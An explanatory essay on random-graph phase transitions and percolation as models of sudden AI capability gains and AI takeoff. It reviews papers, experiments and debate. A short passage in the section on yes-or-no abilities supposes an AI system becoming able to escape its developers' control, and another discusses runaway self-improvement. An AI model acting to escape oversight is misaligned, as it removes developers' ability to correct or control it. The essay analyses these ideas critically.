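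The 1987 prediction still appears in writing about AI. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) quotes it in a proposal for systems that learn as children do. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a popular work, recommends studying such transitions as a better way to think about superhuman machines than extrapolating from faster hardware.

### Hard search problems

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor used the rapid growth of a random graph's largest component as an example of a phase transition. They then looked for similar transitions in NP-complete problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case, although many individual cases are easy.

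One such problem is to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. In a random graph, the probability that one exists rises from near 0 to near 1 around an average degree of log n + log log n, or about 8.8 for 1,000 vertices. Cheeseman and colleagues ran a search program on random graphs and found that it took longest near this boundary. The program soon runs into dead ends and can stop in sparser graphs, and it quickly finds one of the many circuits in denser ones. At the boundary, it spends most of its time on routes that almost work. Colouring a graph with three or four colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, gave the same pattern.

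These transitions concern the probability of a yes-or-no answer, which, unlike the giant component's share of the vertices, can jump in the limit. The paper calls the average degree an "order parameter", which obscures this difference.

Cheeseman and colleagues also suggested that such boundaries might separate hard classes of problems from easy ones. They found a boundary for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, but not for 2-SAT, which is easy. However, 2-SAT also has a sharp threshold, so an abrupt change in the answer does not by itself make a problem hard.

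### Buttons and threads

Kauffman's version needs no mathematics. In the PBS interview *Stuart Kauffman*, he imagines 10,000 buttons on a floor. Someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with thread, now and then lifting a button to see how many others come up with it. At first only one or a few do. Once medium-sized clusters have formed, a few more threads join them into a giant one.

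Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Connectivity-Based Phase Transition* traces the image to Kauffman's 1995 book *At Home in the Universe*, and the mathematics to Gilbert and to Erdős and Rényi. By 2011, the giant component was a frequently cited example of emergence (Bolognesi, *Giant Component in Random Graph*).

Kauffman used the buttons to explain how chemistry could start to reproduce itself. In a collectively autocatalytic set, each member forms faster because of a molecule in the set or its food supply, so the set can reproduce as a whole even if no member copies itself. Kauffman and Roli (2024), in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, assume that each molecule has the same small probability of catalysing each reaction. As molecules become longer and more varied, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. For example, a chain of ten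 units can form from two shorter chains in nine ways. Each molecule therefore catalyses more reactions on average, and according to Kauffman and Roli, a self-sustaining set appears when that average is between one and two. If the probability of catalysis is one in a million, that takes between one and two million possible reactions.

Kauffman overstates how abrupt the graph transition is. He says in the interview that with infinitely many buttons the curve would be a "step function", and he and Roli call the transition "first order", physicists' term for discontinuous. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) correctly classifies it as continuous, or second-order. Even with infinitely many buttons, the giant cluster holds only about 31 percent of them when there are 20 percent more threads than the critical number.

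The claim about life depends only partly on this error. A chemical system either contains an autocatalytic set or doesn't, and the probability that it does can rise steeply even if the largest cluster grows smoothly. But the molecules in such a set must each have a catalyst as well as being connected, so one can't tell from the buttons alone when a set will appear.

### Skills as vertices

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) applies the giant component most directly to language models. The vertices of its graph are skills, and two skills share an edge if they occur together often enough in the training data and the model has already acquired the simpler skills that both require. Nayak and Varshney also assume that combination is transitive, so a model that has seen enough examples combining skill A with B, and B with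 C, can combine A with C. Under this assumption, the model can do any task whose skills all lie in one component.

With more computing power, developers can train on more text, which adds edges. Past a threshold, a giant component forms and the model can combine most pairs of skills. More advanced skills have their own graph and need more joint examples per edge, so their giant component appears later. Performance on a task that requires skills from several levels can therefore plateau and then rise again.

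Nayak and Varshney use this model to answer critics who call sudden abilities a mirage. These critics argue that counting only fully correct answers can produce a jump in scores while a finer measure improves steadily. Nayak and Varshney accept this but maintain that the underlying ability to combine skills undergoes a true phase transition. If the skill graph behaves like an Erdős–Rényi graph, however, that transition is continuous.

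*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) describes a related model in which the number of texts per skill corresponds to the average degree. In one example, the learned skills form a giant component once there are about 1.5 texts per skill, and the lowest such ratio in any of the cases considered is 1.1. Much of the abruptness comes from an earlier step, when the learner acquires the skills. It can learn a new skill from a text only if it already knows the others in that text, so each skill it learns makes more texts usable. This process is more like the 3-core, where each vertex needs at least three neighbors in the core, than the giant component.

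*Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (2025) uses the theorem itself in a proof about methods that language models apply when answering a question. A random graph G(n,p) contains all the correct links, and a random fraction η of them are known in advance. The known links form a giant component if npη is above 1, and its share of the vertices solves the survival equation with c = npη. A random graph with a million vertices needs an average degree of about 14 to be connected, so knowing slightly more than 7 percent of its links would be enough for a giant component.

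### Boiling water and uranium

Outside technical papers, writers on AI tend to choose more familiar examples. ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* reports on networks that suddenly switch from relying on the position of words to relying on their meaning, and compares this to water turning to steam. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* uses uranium as an example of a quantitative increase that brings a sharp qualitative change. Even Kauffman compares his buttons to freezing water.

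The examples are not interchangeable. Boiling and freezing are true jumps, so uranium is a closer match for the giant component.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use uranium as an example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases several more neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other nuclei without splitting them, and others cause further splits. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. Adding uranium raises k smoothly. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and can run away if k is above 1, even though individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "threshold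 effect" and argue that there could be one in AI even if progress looks smooth.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that intelligence has such thresholds. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but very similar in structure, and our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows which change made the difference or how far AI is from an equivalent one. Their candidates for a threshold in AI include better long-term memory and the ability to build better AI systems. Their main conclusion is that superhuman AI would be fatal whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and the possibility of a threshold is their reason for acting early.

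The chain reaction is a branching process, like the early stages of the search for a component, with k in place of c. At k = 0.99, one neutron leads to an average total of 100, including itself. The number of neutrons per split does not follow the Poisson distribution, which changes the survival probability but not the threshold.

Above the threshold, different things limit the two processes. In a graph, the search runs short of unseen vertices, so at c = 1.01 the giant component holds only about 2 percent of the graph. A chain reaction at k = 1.01 keeps growing until something lowers k, such as heat, expansion or a control rod. But it grows slowly at first, and a millionfold increase takes about 1,390 generations at k = 1.01 and 145 at k = 1.1. It seems sudden because a generation of neutrons is so short. If a generation in AI were one round of systems building better systems, and each round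 took months, the same threshold could produce a change that took decades.

The debate over AI involves two separate hypotheses. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* credits the term to Ben Garfinkel and describes it as a series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. The "explosive aftermath" hypothesis concerns what happens once such systems exist. The giant component illustrates sudden emergence, while the chain reaction mainly illustrates the explosive aftermath.

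### From links to abilities

The giant component appeals partly because it is a proven example of how adding more of the same can produce something new. Edges are added one at a time, all of the same kind, and the edge that takes the total past n/2 is no different from the one before. Yet soon after that point the graph has a giant component, which it lacked before, and the survival equation gives the component's size exactly.

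Nayak and Varshney give the most explicit argument from the giant component to AI. They argue that difficult tasks require combining several skills, and that training steadily adds links between skills. Once there are enough links, most skills become combinable at about the same time, which should make many difficult tasks possible together.

The survival equation shows how steep this would be. If the skill graph is an Erdős–Rényi graph with very many vertices, a task that needs m random skills is possible only if all m lie in the giant component, which has probability y^m:

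| Average links per skill, c | Tasks with two skills | Tasks with five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% |

Requiring several skills makes the start more gradual. Just above the threshold, y grows in proportion to c − 1, so y² grows in proportion to (c − 1)² and y⁵ to (c − 1)⁵. Five-skill tasks become common only well past the critical point, and going from 0.3 percent to 74 percent of them requires the number of links to grow by a factor of 2.5.

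The rise can be steeper if the number of links grows faster than the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, a link requires at least five joint examples, and the number of examples for each pair follows a Poisson distribution. The average degree then rises from 1.2 to 3 as the average number of examples per pair rises from 0.77 to 0.95. Only 24 percent more data per pair would take five-skill tasks from rare to common. In this version, most of the abruptness comes from the rule for making a link, which is not part of the theorem about the giant component.

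### What the analogy leaves open

The vertices and edges represent different things for different authors. They are processes and triggers for Huberman and Hogg, molecules and catalysed reactions for Kauffman, and skills and joint examples for Nayak and Varshney. There is no agreed list of the skills in a language model, so nobody can say whether its average degree is above 1, the threshold for a giant component. A random-graph model with specified vertices and edges could also provide advance warning, because the susceptibility of a random graph rises long before the giant component appears.

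Links between skills are also unlikely to be random. Developers choose training data to correct weaknesses they find, and general skills such as reading are probably hubs, connected to far more tasks than other skills are. Hubs strongly affect how a giant component grows, and enough of them would make its growth look like gradual progress. Defenders of the picture can reply that the threshold survives many changes to the model. Kauffman and Roli say that autocatalytic sets form in much the same way whether catalysis is spread evenly or follows a power law, but the giant component is more sensitive to hubs.

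Even with random links, the share of vertices in the giant component is continuous, so the theorem cannot supply the discontinuity that some readers think is missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects reviewers' complaints that their book assumes a "phase change" between today's systems and superhuman ones without explaining it.

People can also supply the links that AI lacks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments for sudden progress, points out that a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. An AI system missing a few skills can therefore be useful long before its own skills form a connected whole.

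This works less well for speed. If AI does half of a job's tasks in negligible time and people do the rest, the job goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, at 99 percent a hundred times, and at 100 percent people no longer limit it. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks. AI Impacts concedes a version of this point, noting that a human driver can't benefit from the speed of a computer that thinks fast but drives unsafely.

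AI Impacts also doubts the comparison with human evolution. Evolution did not select for building rockets, so a small change in brains could have a large side effect on that ability. But developers aim directly at usefulness and would probably build something somewhat worse than a human first. The review found only about five verified cases in which a technology made more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step. Its examples include nuclear weapons, which use a real chain reaction and were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not clearly in cost-effectiveness.

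### Yes-or-no abilities on a smooth trend

A better reply to the continuity objection is that the change that matters may be a yes-or-no event. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve gradually until one reaches the next island. An AI system becoming able to escape its developers' control, or to do their research without them, may be such an event. In a random graph, the giant component reaching half of the vertices has a sharp threshold, even though the component grows smoothly.

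The more chance averages out, the sharper such an event is. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Its expected score against a fixed opponent then takes about 15 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Its probability of winning a 100-game match against that opponent, if no games are drawn, rises from 10 to 90 percent in less than two years. The program improves at the same rate in both cases, but luck affects the result of a 100-game match less than the result of a single game.

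AI Impacts objects that developers would see a valuable cutoff coming. If a gun that fires at 500 metres per second were worth a hundred times more than a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed early. The first such gun would then be very expensive, so value for money would not jump. This objection depends on developers knowing where the cutoff is, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI developers know this.

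The best-known smooth trend in AI is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post from the evaluation organisation METR, that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling at this rate, it will grow tenfold in a year and pass 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months.

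*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and supports the doubling time more than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor shifts the date of any fixed cutoff by a little over four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

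If a decisive ability depended on reaching a known time horizon, the trend would therefore make its arrival fairly predictable, even if it seemed abrupt. But the trend does not show which horizon that would be, or whether time horizon is the right quantity to watch.

It also does not settle whether AI research will become a chain reaction. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this loop is strong enough to speed up over time with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, and considers an accelerating loop moderately more likely than before. But such a shortage could still appear later, and Davidson calls runaway progress "far from inevitable".

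## What have percolation models of learning in neural networks shown?

Percolation models have predicted how one learning transition shifts when the training data change, but researchers have not yet measured a giant component inside a neural network. In the most direct test, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language, and one transition moved roughly as random graph theory predicts. Experiments with many training runs suggest that some other sudden gains work differently.

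### An artificial language

The networks were small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The language they were trained on has a grammar, which sets the order of subjects, verbs and other parts of speech, and rules about which words fit together. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The training language's own words are labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

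The standard version has 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties, which describe them. Both are split evenly among ten classes, and every property in a class suits every entity in that class. Each class therefore has 90 entities, 1,800 properties and 162,000 valid pairs. The training data contain only a random 15 percent of these pairs, so a network that accepts one of the remaining pairs must have inferred that it is valid.

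The model had to produce any valid sentence in 80 percent of the training examples, put a scrambled sentence in the right order in 10 percent, and produce a sentence containing certain words in the other 10 percent. Each training step used 128 new examples, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves discontinuously, performance improves on several tasks at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the network learning some general regularity in the data.

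The networks learned in three phases:

1. They learned the grammar within about 100 steps.
2. At about 1,000 steps, they learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Accuracy on this rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and scores on the two narrower tasks jumped soon afterwards.
3. After roughly 10,000 steps, they began to learn which properties suit which entities. Accuracy had hovered just above 10 percent, the level of guessing among ten classes. It then rose with the logarithm of the number of steps, to between 30 and 35 percent.

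By the paper's estimate, memorised pairs alone would give at most 15 to 20 percent in the third phase, so the networks must have inferred some pairs. The percolation model covers only this phase, although the most abrupt changes occur in the first two.

### The threshold of a two-sided graph

The model's vertices are entities and properties. An edge joins an entity to a property once the two have appeared together in the training data, and the control parameter p is the share of possible pairs that have appeared. Suppose the data include statements that women eat, students eat and students jump. A path then leads from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump", so the network could infer that women jump. Lubana and colleagues propose that the network generalises to a whole class when a giant component connects most of the class in this way.

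The threshold follows from the same search as in an ordinary random graph. With E entities and K properties, an entity leads to about Kp properties, and each of these leads to about Ep further entities. Each entity therefore leads to EKp² others, and a giant component appears when this number passes 1:

p = 1/√(EK).

At that point the network has seen about √(EK) different entity-property pairs, which is 402 for one class with E = 90 entities and K = 1,800 properties. There are about 81,000 ways to choose two of these pairs, and one in 1,800 of these choices has the same property in both pairs, which links two entities. That makes 45 links among 90 entities, or half as many links as vertices, which is Erdős and Rényi's threshold.

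The transition is also continuous, as in the Erdős–Rényi graph. In a large graph with 20 properties per entity and 20 percent more edges than the threshold, the giant component would contain 47 percent of the entities and 12 percent of the properties. A randomly chosen entity and property would both lie in it only 6 percent of the time. The model therefore predicts a gradual start, which fits the third phase better than it fits the paper's definition of emergence. An earlier version of the paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, required only "nonlinear" improvement in its definition.

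### How far the transition moved

If the number of entities stays fixed, the transition should come later in proportion to √K. Lubana and colleagues tested this with 16 values of K between 14,800 and 38,800. They divided the number of steps by a power of K and looked for the power that made the learning curves line up. The 2024 version gives the details:

| Task | Entities | Exponent of K | Implied delay from smallest to largest K |
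|---|---|---|---|
| Producing valid sentences | 900 or 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.6-fold |
| Unscrambling, curves lined up | 900 | 1.5 | 4.2-fold |
| Unscrambling, fitted turning points | not specified | 1.4 | 3.9-fold |
| Unscrambling, curves lined up | 1,800 | 2.0 | 6.9-fold |

The first row agrees with the theory. As expected, adding properties did not delay the learning of grammar or verbs. The exponents for unscrambling are much larger, and Lubana and colleagues do not explain them.

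The exponent of 0.5 is weaker evidence than a fitted exponent would be, because it comes from comparing curves by eye. For one of the measures, the 2024 version reports that any exponent between 0.5 and 1 is plausible, and uses 0.5 because it aligns the turning points better.

A square-root law is also not unique to giant components. After m sightings, about m²/(2K) pairs of sightings share a property, so any process that needs a fixed number of such pairs would take a time proportional to √K. Percolation needs a number of pairs proportional to E, so measuring how the transition time depends on E would be a more specific test of percolation. The experiments used only two values of E. They checked whether the exponent of K was the same for both, but not whether doubling E delayed the transition by a factor of √2.

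The timing is also a problem. About a quarter of the sentences pair an entity with a property, which makes 32 pairs per step. The ten classes together need about 4,025 different pairs to reach the threshold. The giant components should therefore appear after about 130 steps, but the observed change came after thousands of steps.

One possible reason is that a network must see a pair several times before the pair counts as an edge. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four sightings in their estimate for memorisation. Requiring four moves the threshold to about 7,300 steps, close to the observed change. But the delay then grows approximately as K^0.85, or 2.3-fold over the tested range, whereas the simple model gives the right exponent and 1.6-fold growth.

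The theory also assumes that a network can infer a pair through a path of any length. If the network could infer a pair only through one other entity and one other property, it would need about 30,000 pairs, and this number would grow like K^(2/3).

The experiments measured a shift in the learning curves but not the size of any cluster inside the network, so the link to the threshold formula, a mathematical result about random graphs, remains an analogy. The 2024 version acknowledges that cluster size is difficult to measure and uses accuracy and probability scores as substitutes.

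### Skill graphs with and without a giant component

Nayak and Varshney's model of language models does include a giant component, but it appears only after the learner has acquired concepts from texts. The learner can acquire a concept if it already knows all the others in the same text. Engineers use the same procedure, called peeling, to restore lost symbols in low-density parity-check codes, a family of error-correcting codes. They can recover a symbol when a check involves no other missing symbol. From the theory of these codes, Nayak and Varshney derive that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, in agreement with an empirical rule from 2022.

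The learned concepts then provide the links in the skill graphs, which Nayak and Varshney treat as Erdős–Rényi graphs, one for each level. Higher levels emerge later, partly because a link requires the prerequisites of both skills. If each skill has three prerequisites and half of the lower-level skills are in their giant component, both sets of prerequisites are available with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. In the model, performance plateaus between rises when the skills a task needs are concentrated around several separate levels. If they are spread around a single level, performance rises in one smooth transition despite the delay.

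Nayak and Varshney assume that the links between skills are independent, and the giant component then follows from a theorem. But one text can link several skills at once, so real links would tend to come in groups. They compare their calculated results with published figures for language models, but do not measure a skill graph in a trained network.

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* keeps the texts in the graph and obtains a condition much like the two-sided threshold. Suppose each text needs s skills on average, there are R texts per skill, and the learner has acquired a share ζ of the skills. A skill appears in about sR texts, and each of these contains about sζ other learned skills. A giant component of learned skills therefore requires

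s²Rζ > 1.

This model can produce a true jump because the peeling process can make ζ, the share of skills learned, jump. By the paper's equations, with five skills per text, the jump comes at about 2.46 texts per skill, where ζ goes from 23 percent to nearly 100 percent. Almost every learned skill belongs to the giant component at that point, so the component's size jumps too.

The equations assume that the learned skills are scattered independently over the graph. Simulations with 20,000 vertices broadly agree with the equations except when texts contain only one or two skills on average, where this assumption fails. Both describe an idealised learner rather than a neural network.

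*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) also uses a random graph of skills and texts, in which an edge means that a text requires a skill. The graph is used to calculate how a model's errors are distributed over skills, and no giant component appears in the theory. The theory assumes the empirical scaling laws, by which ten times more parameters and data roughly halve the avoidable part of a model's prediction error.

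From this, Arora and Goyal prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion combinations of four, too many for the training data to contain them all, so a model that handles a substantial share of them must handle some that were not in the data. But competence rises smoothly, and they call the process "slow emergence".

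More recent work has not settled whether connectivity causes sudden gains in real language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that an ability appears exactly when a graph of learned regularities percolates. This is the model's central assumption, not a new measurement. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) instead proposes percolation as a model for artificial data.

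*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports a measured threshold for combining knowledge. Networks were trained on short chains of linked facts and then had to reproduce longer ones. They did poorly when the training chains were less than 0.3 times as long as the full chain, and were nearly perfect at 0.3. The ability to join separate pieces of knowledge can therefore appear suddenly, but the result does not show that a giant component causes it.

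### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and data can turn out differently because training starts from random values, which are generated from a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one.

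They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the model did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some runs still failed, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or higher. So the experiment mainly shows the model relearning how to format its answers, not gaining new knowledge.

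In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues still find the two groups when they use continuous measures of error, although the probability of success often changes smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring, which critics blame for sudden gains, therefore does not explain the split.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They compared ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The successful runs each improved abruptly but at different times, and larger models improved earlier on average.

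The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer selects which earlier words to use. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the model just after the improvement into the model just before it, which recovered most of the gain. In this case, the bottleneck was finding a few useful patterns, and the experiment provides no evidence that a large network of skills had to connect first.

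### Critical window or two states?

The split between runs does not look much like the critical window of a random graph, where the largest component's size varies widely and continuously from graph to graph, without forming two groups. A yes-or-no score, such as whether the component holds at least half of the vertices, would divide graphs near c = 1.386 into passes and failures, but the fractions of vertices in the component would still form one group. Zhao and colleagues find two groups even in continuous measures.

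The two-state transition in the random-cluster model with q above 2 is a closer match. Near the critical point, a graph in this model has either a giant component or only very small ones. But the range with mixed outcomes shrinks like 1/n in this model, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues establish a comparable law for neural networks. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments on English grammar, some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the relevant sentences favoured the right one.

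The Pythia results also have a simpler possible explanation. If each run improves abruptly at a random time, at any fixed step some runs will have improved and others won't have. Two groups would appear even without two stable states, and they could merge again with longer training.

Lubana and colleagues ran the percolation experiment with three seeds, which is too few to settle the matter. The transitions came at similar times. The critical window would allow some scatter. With 90 entities in a class, n^(−1/3) is 0.22, which corresponds to about 11 percent in the number of pairs at the threshold. But three similar results are also compatible with runs falling into two groups, since a network that succeeds 90 percent of the time would succeed in all three runs 73 percent of the time.

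A clearer test would be to train hundreds of networks on languages of several sizes and record the full range of outcomes near the transition. If percolation is the cause, the results should form a single group whose spread shrinks as the number of entities and properties grows. If the results instead form two groups that persist as those numbers grow, with few results in between, that would point to a different mechanism.
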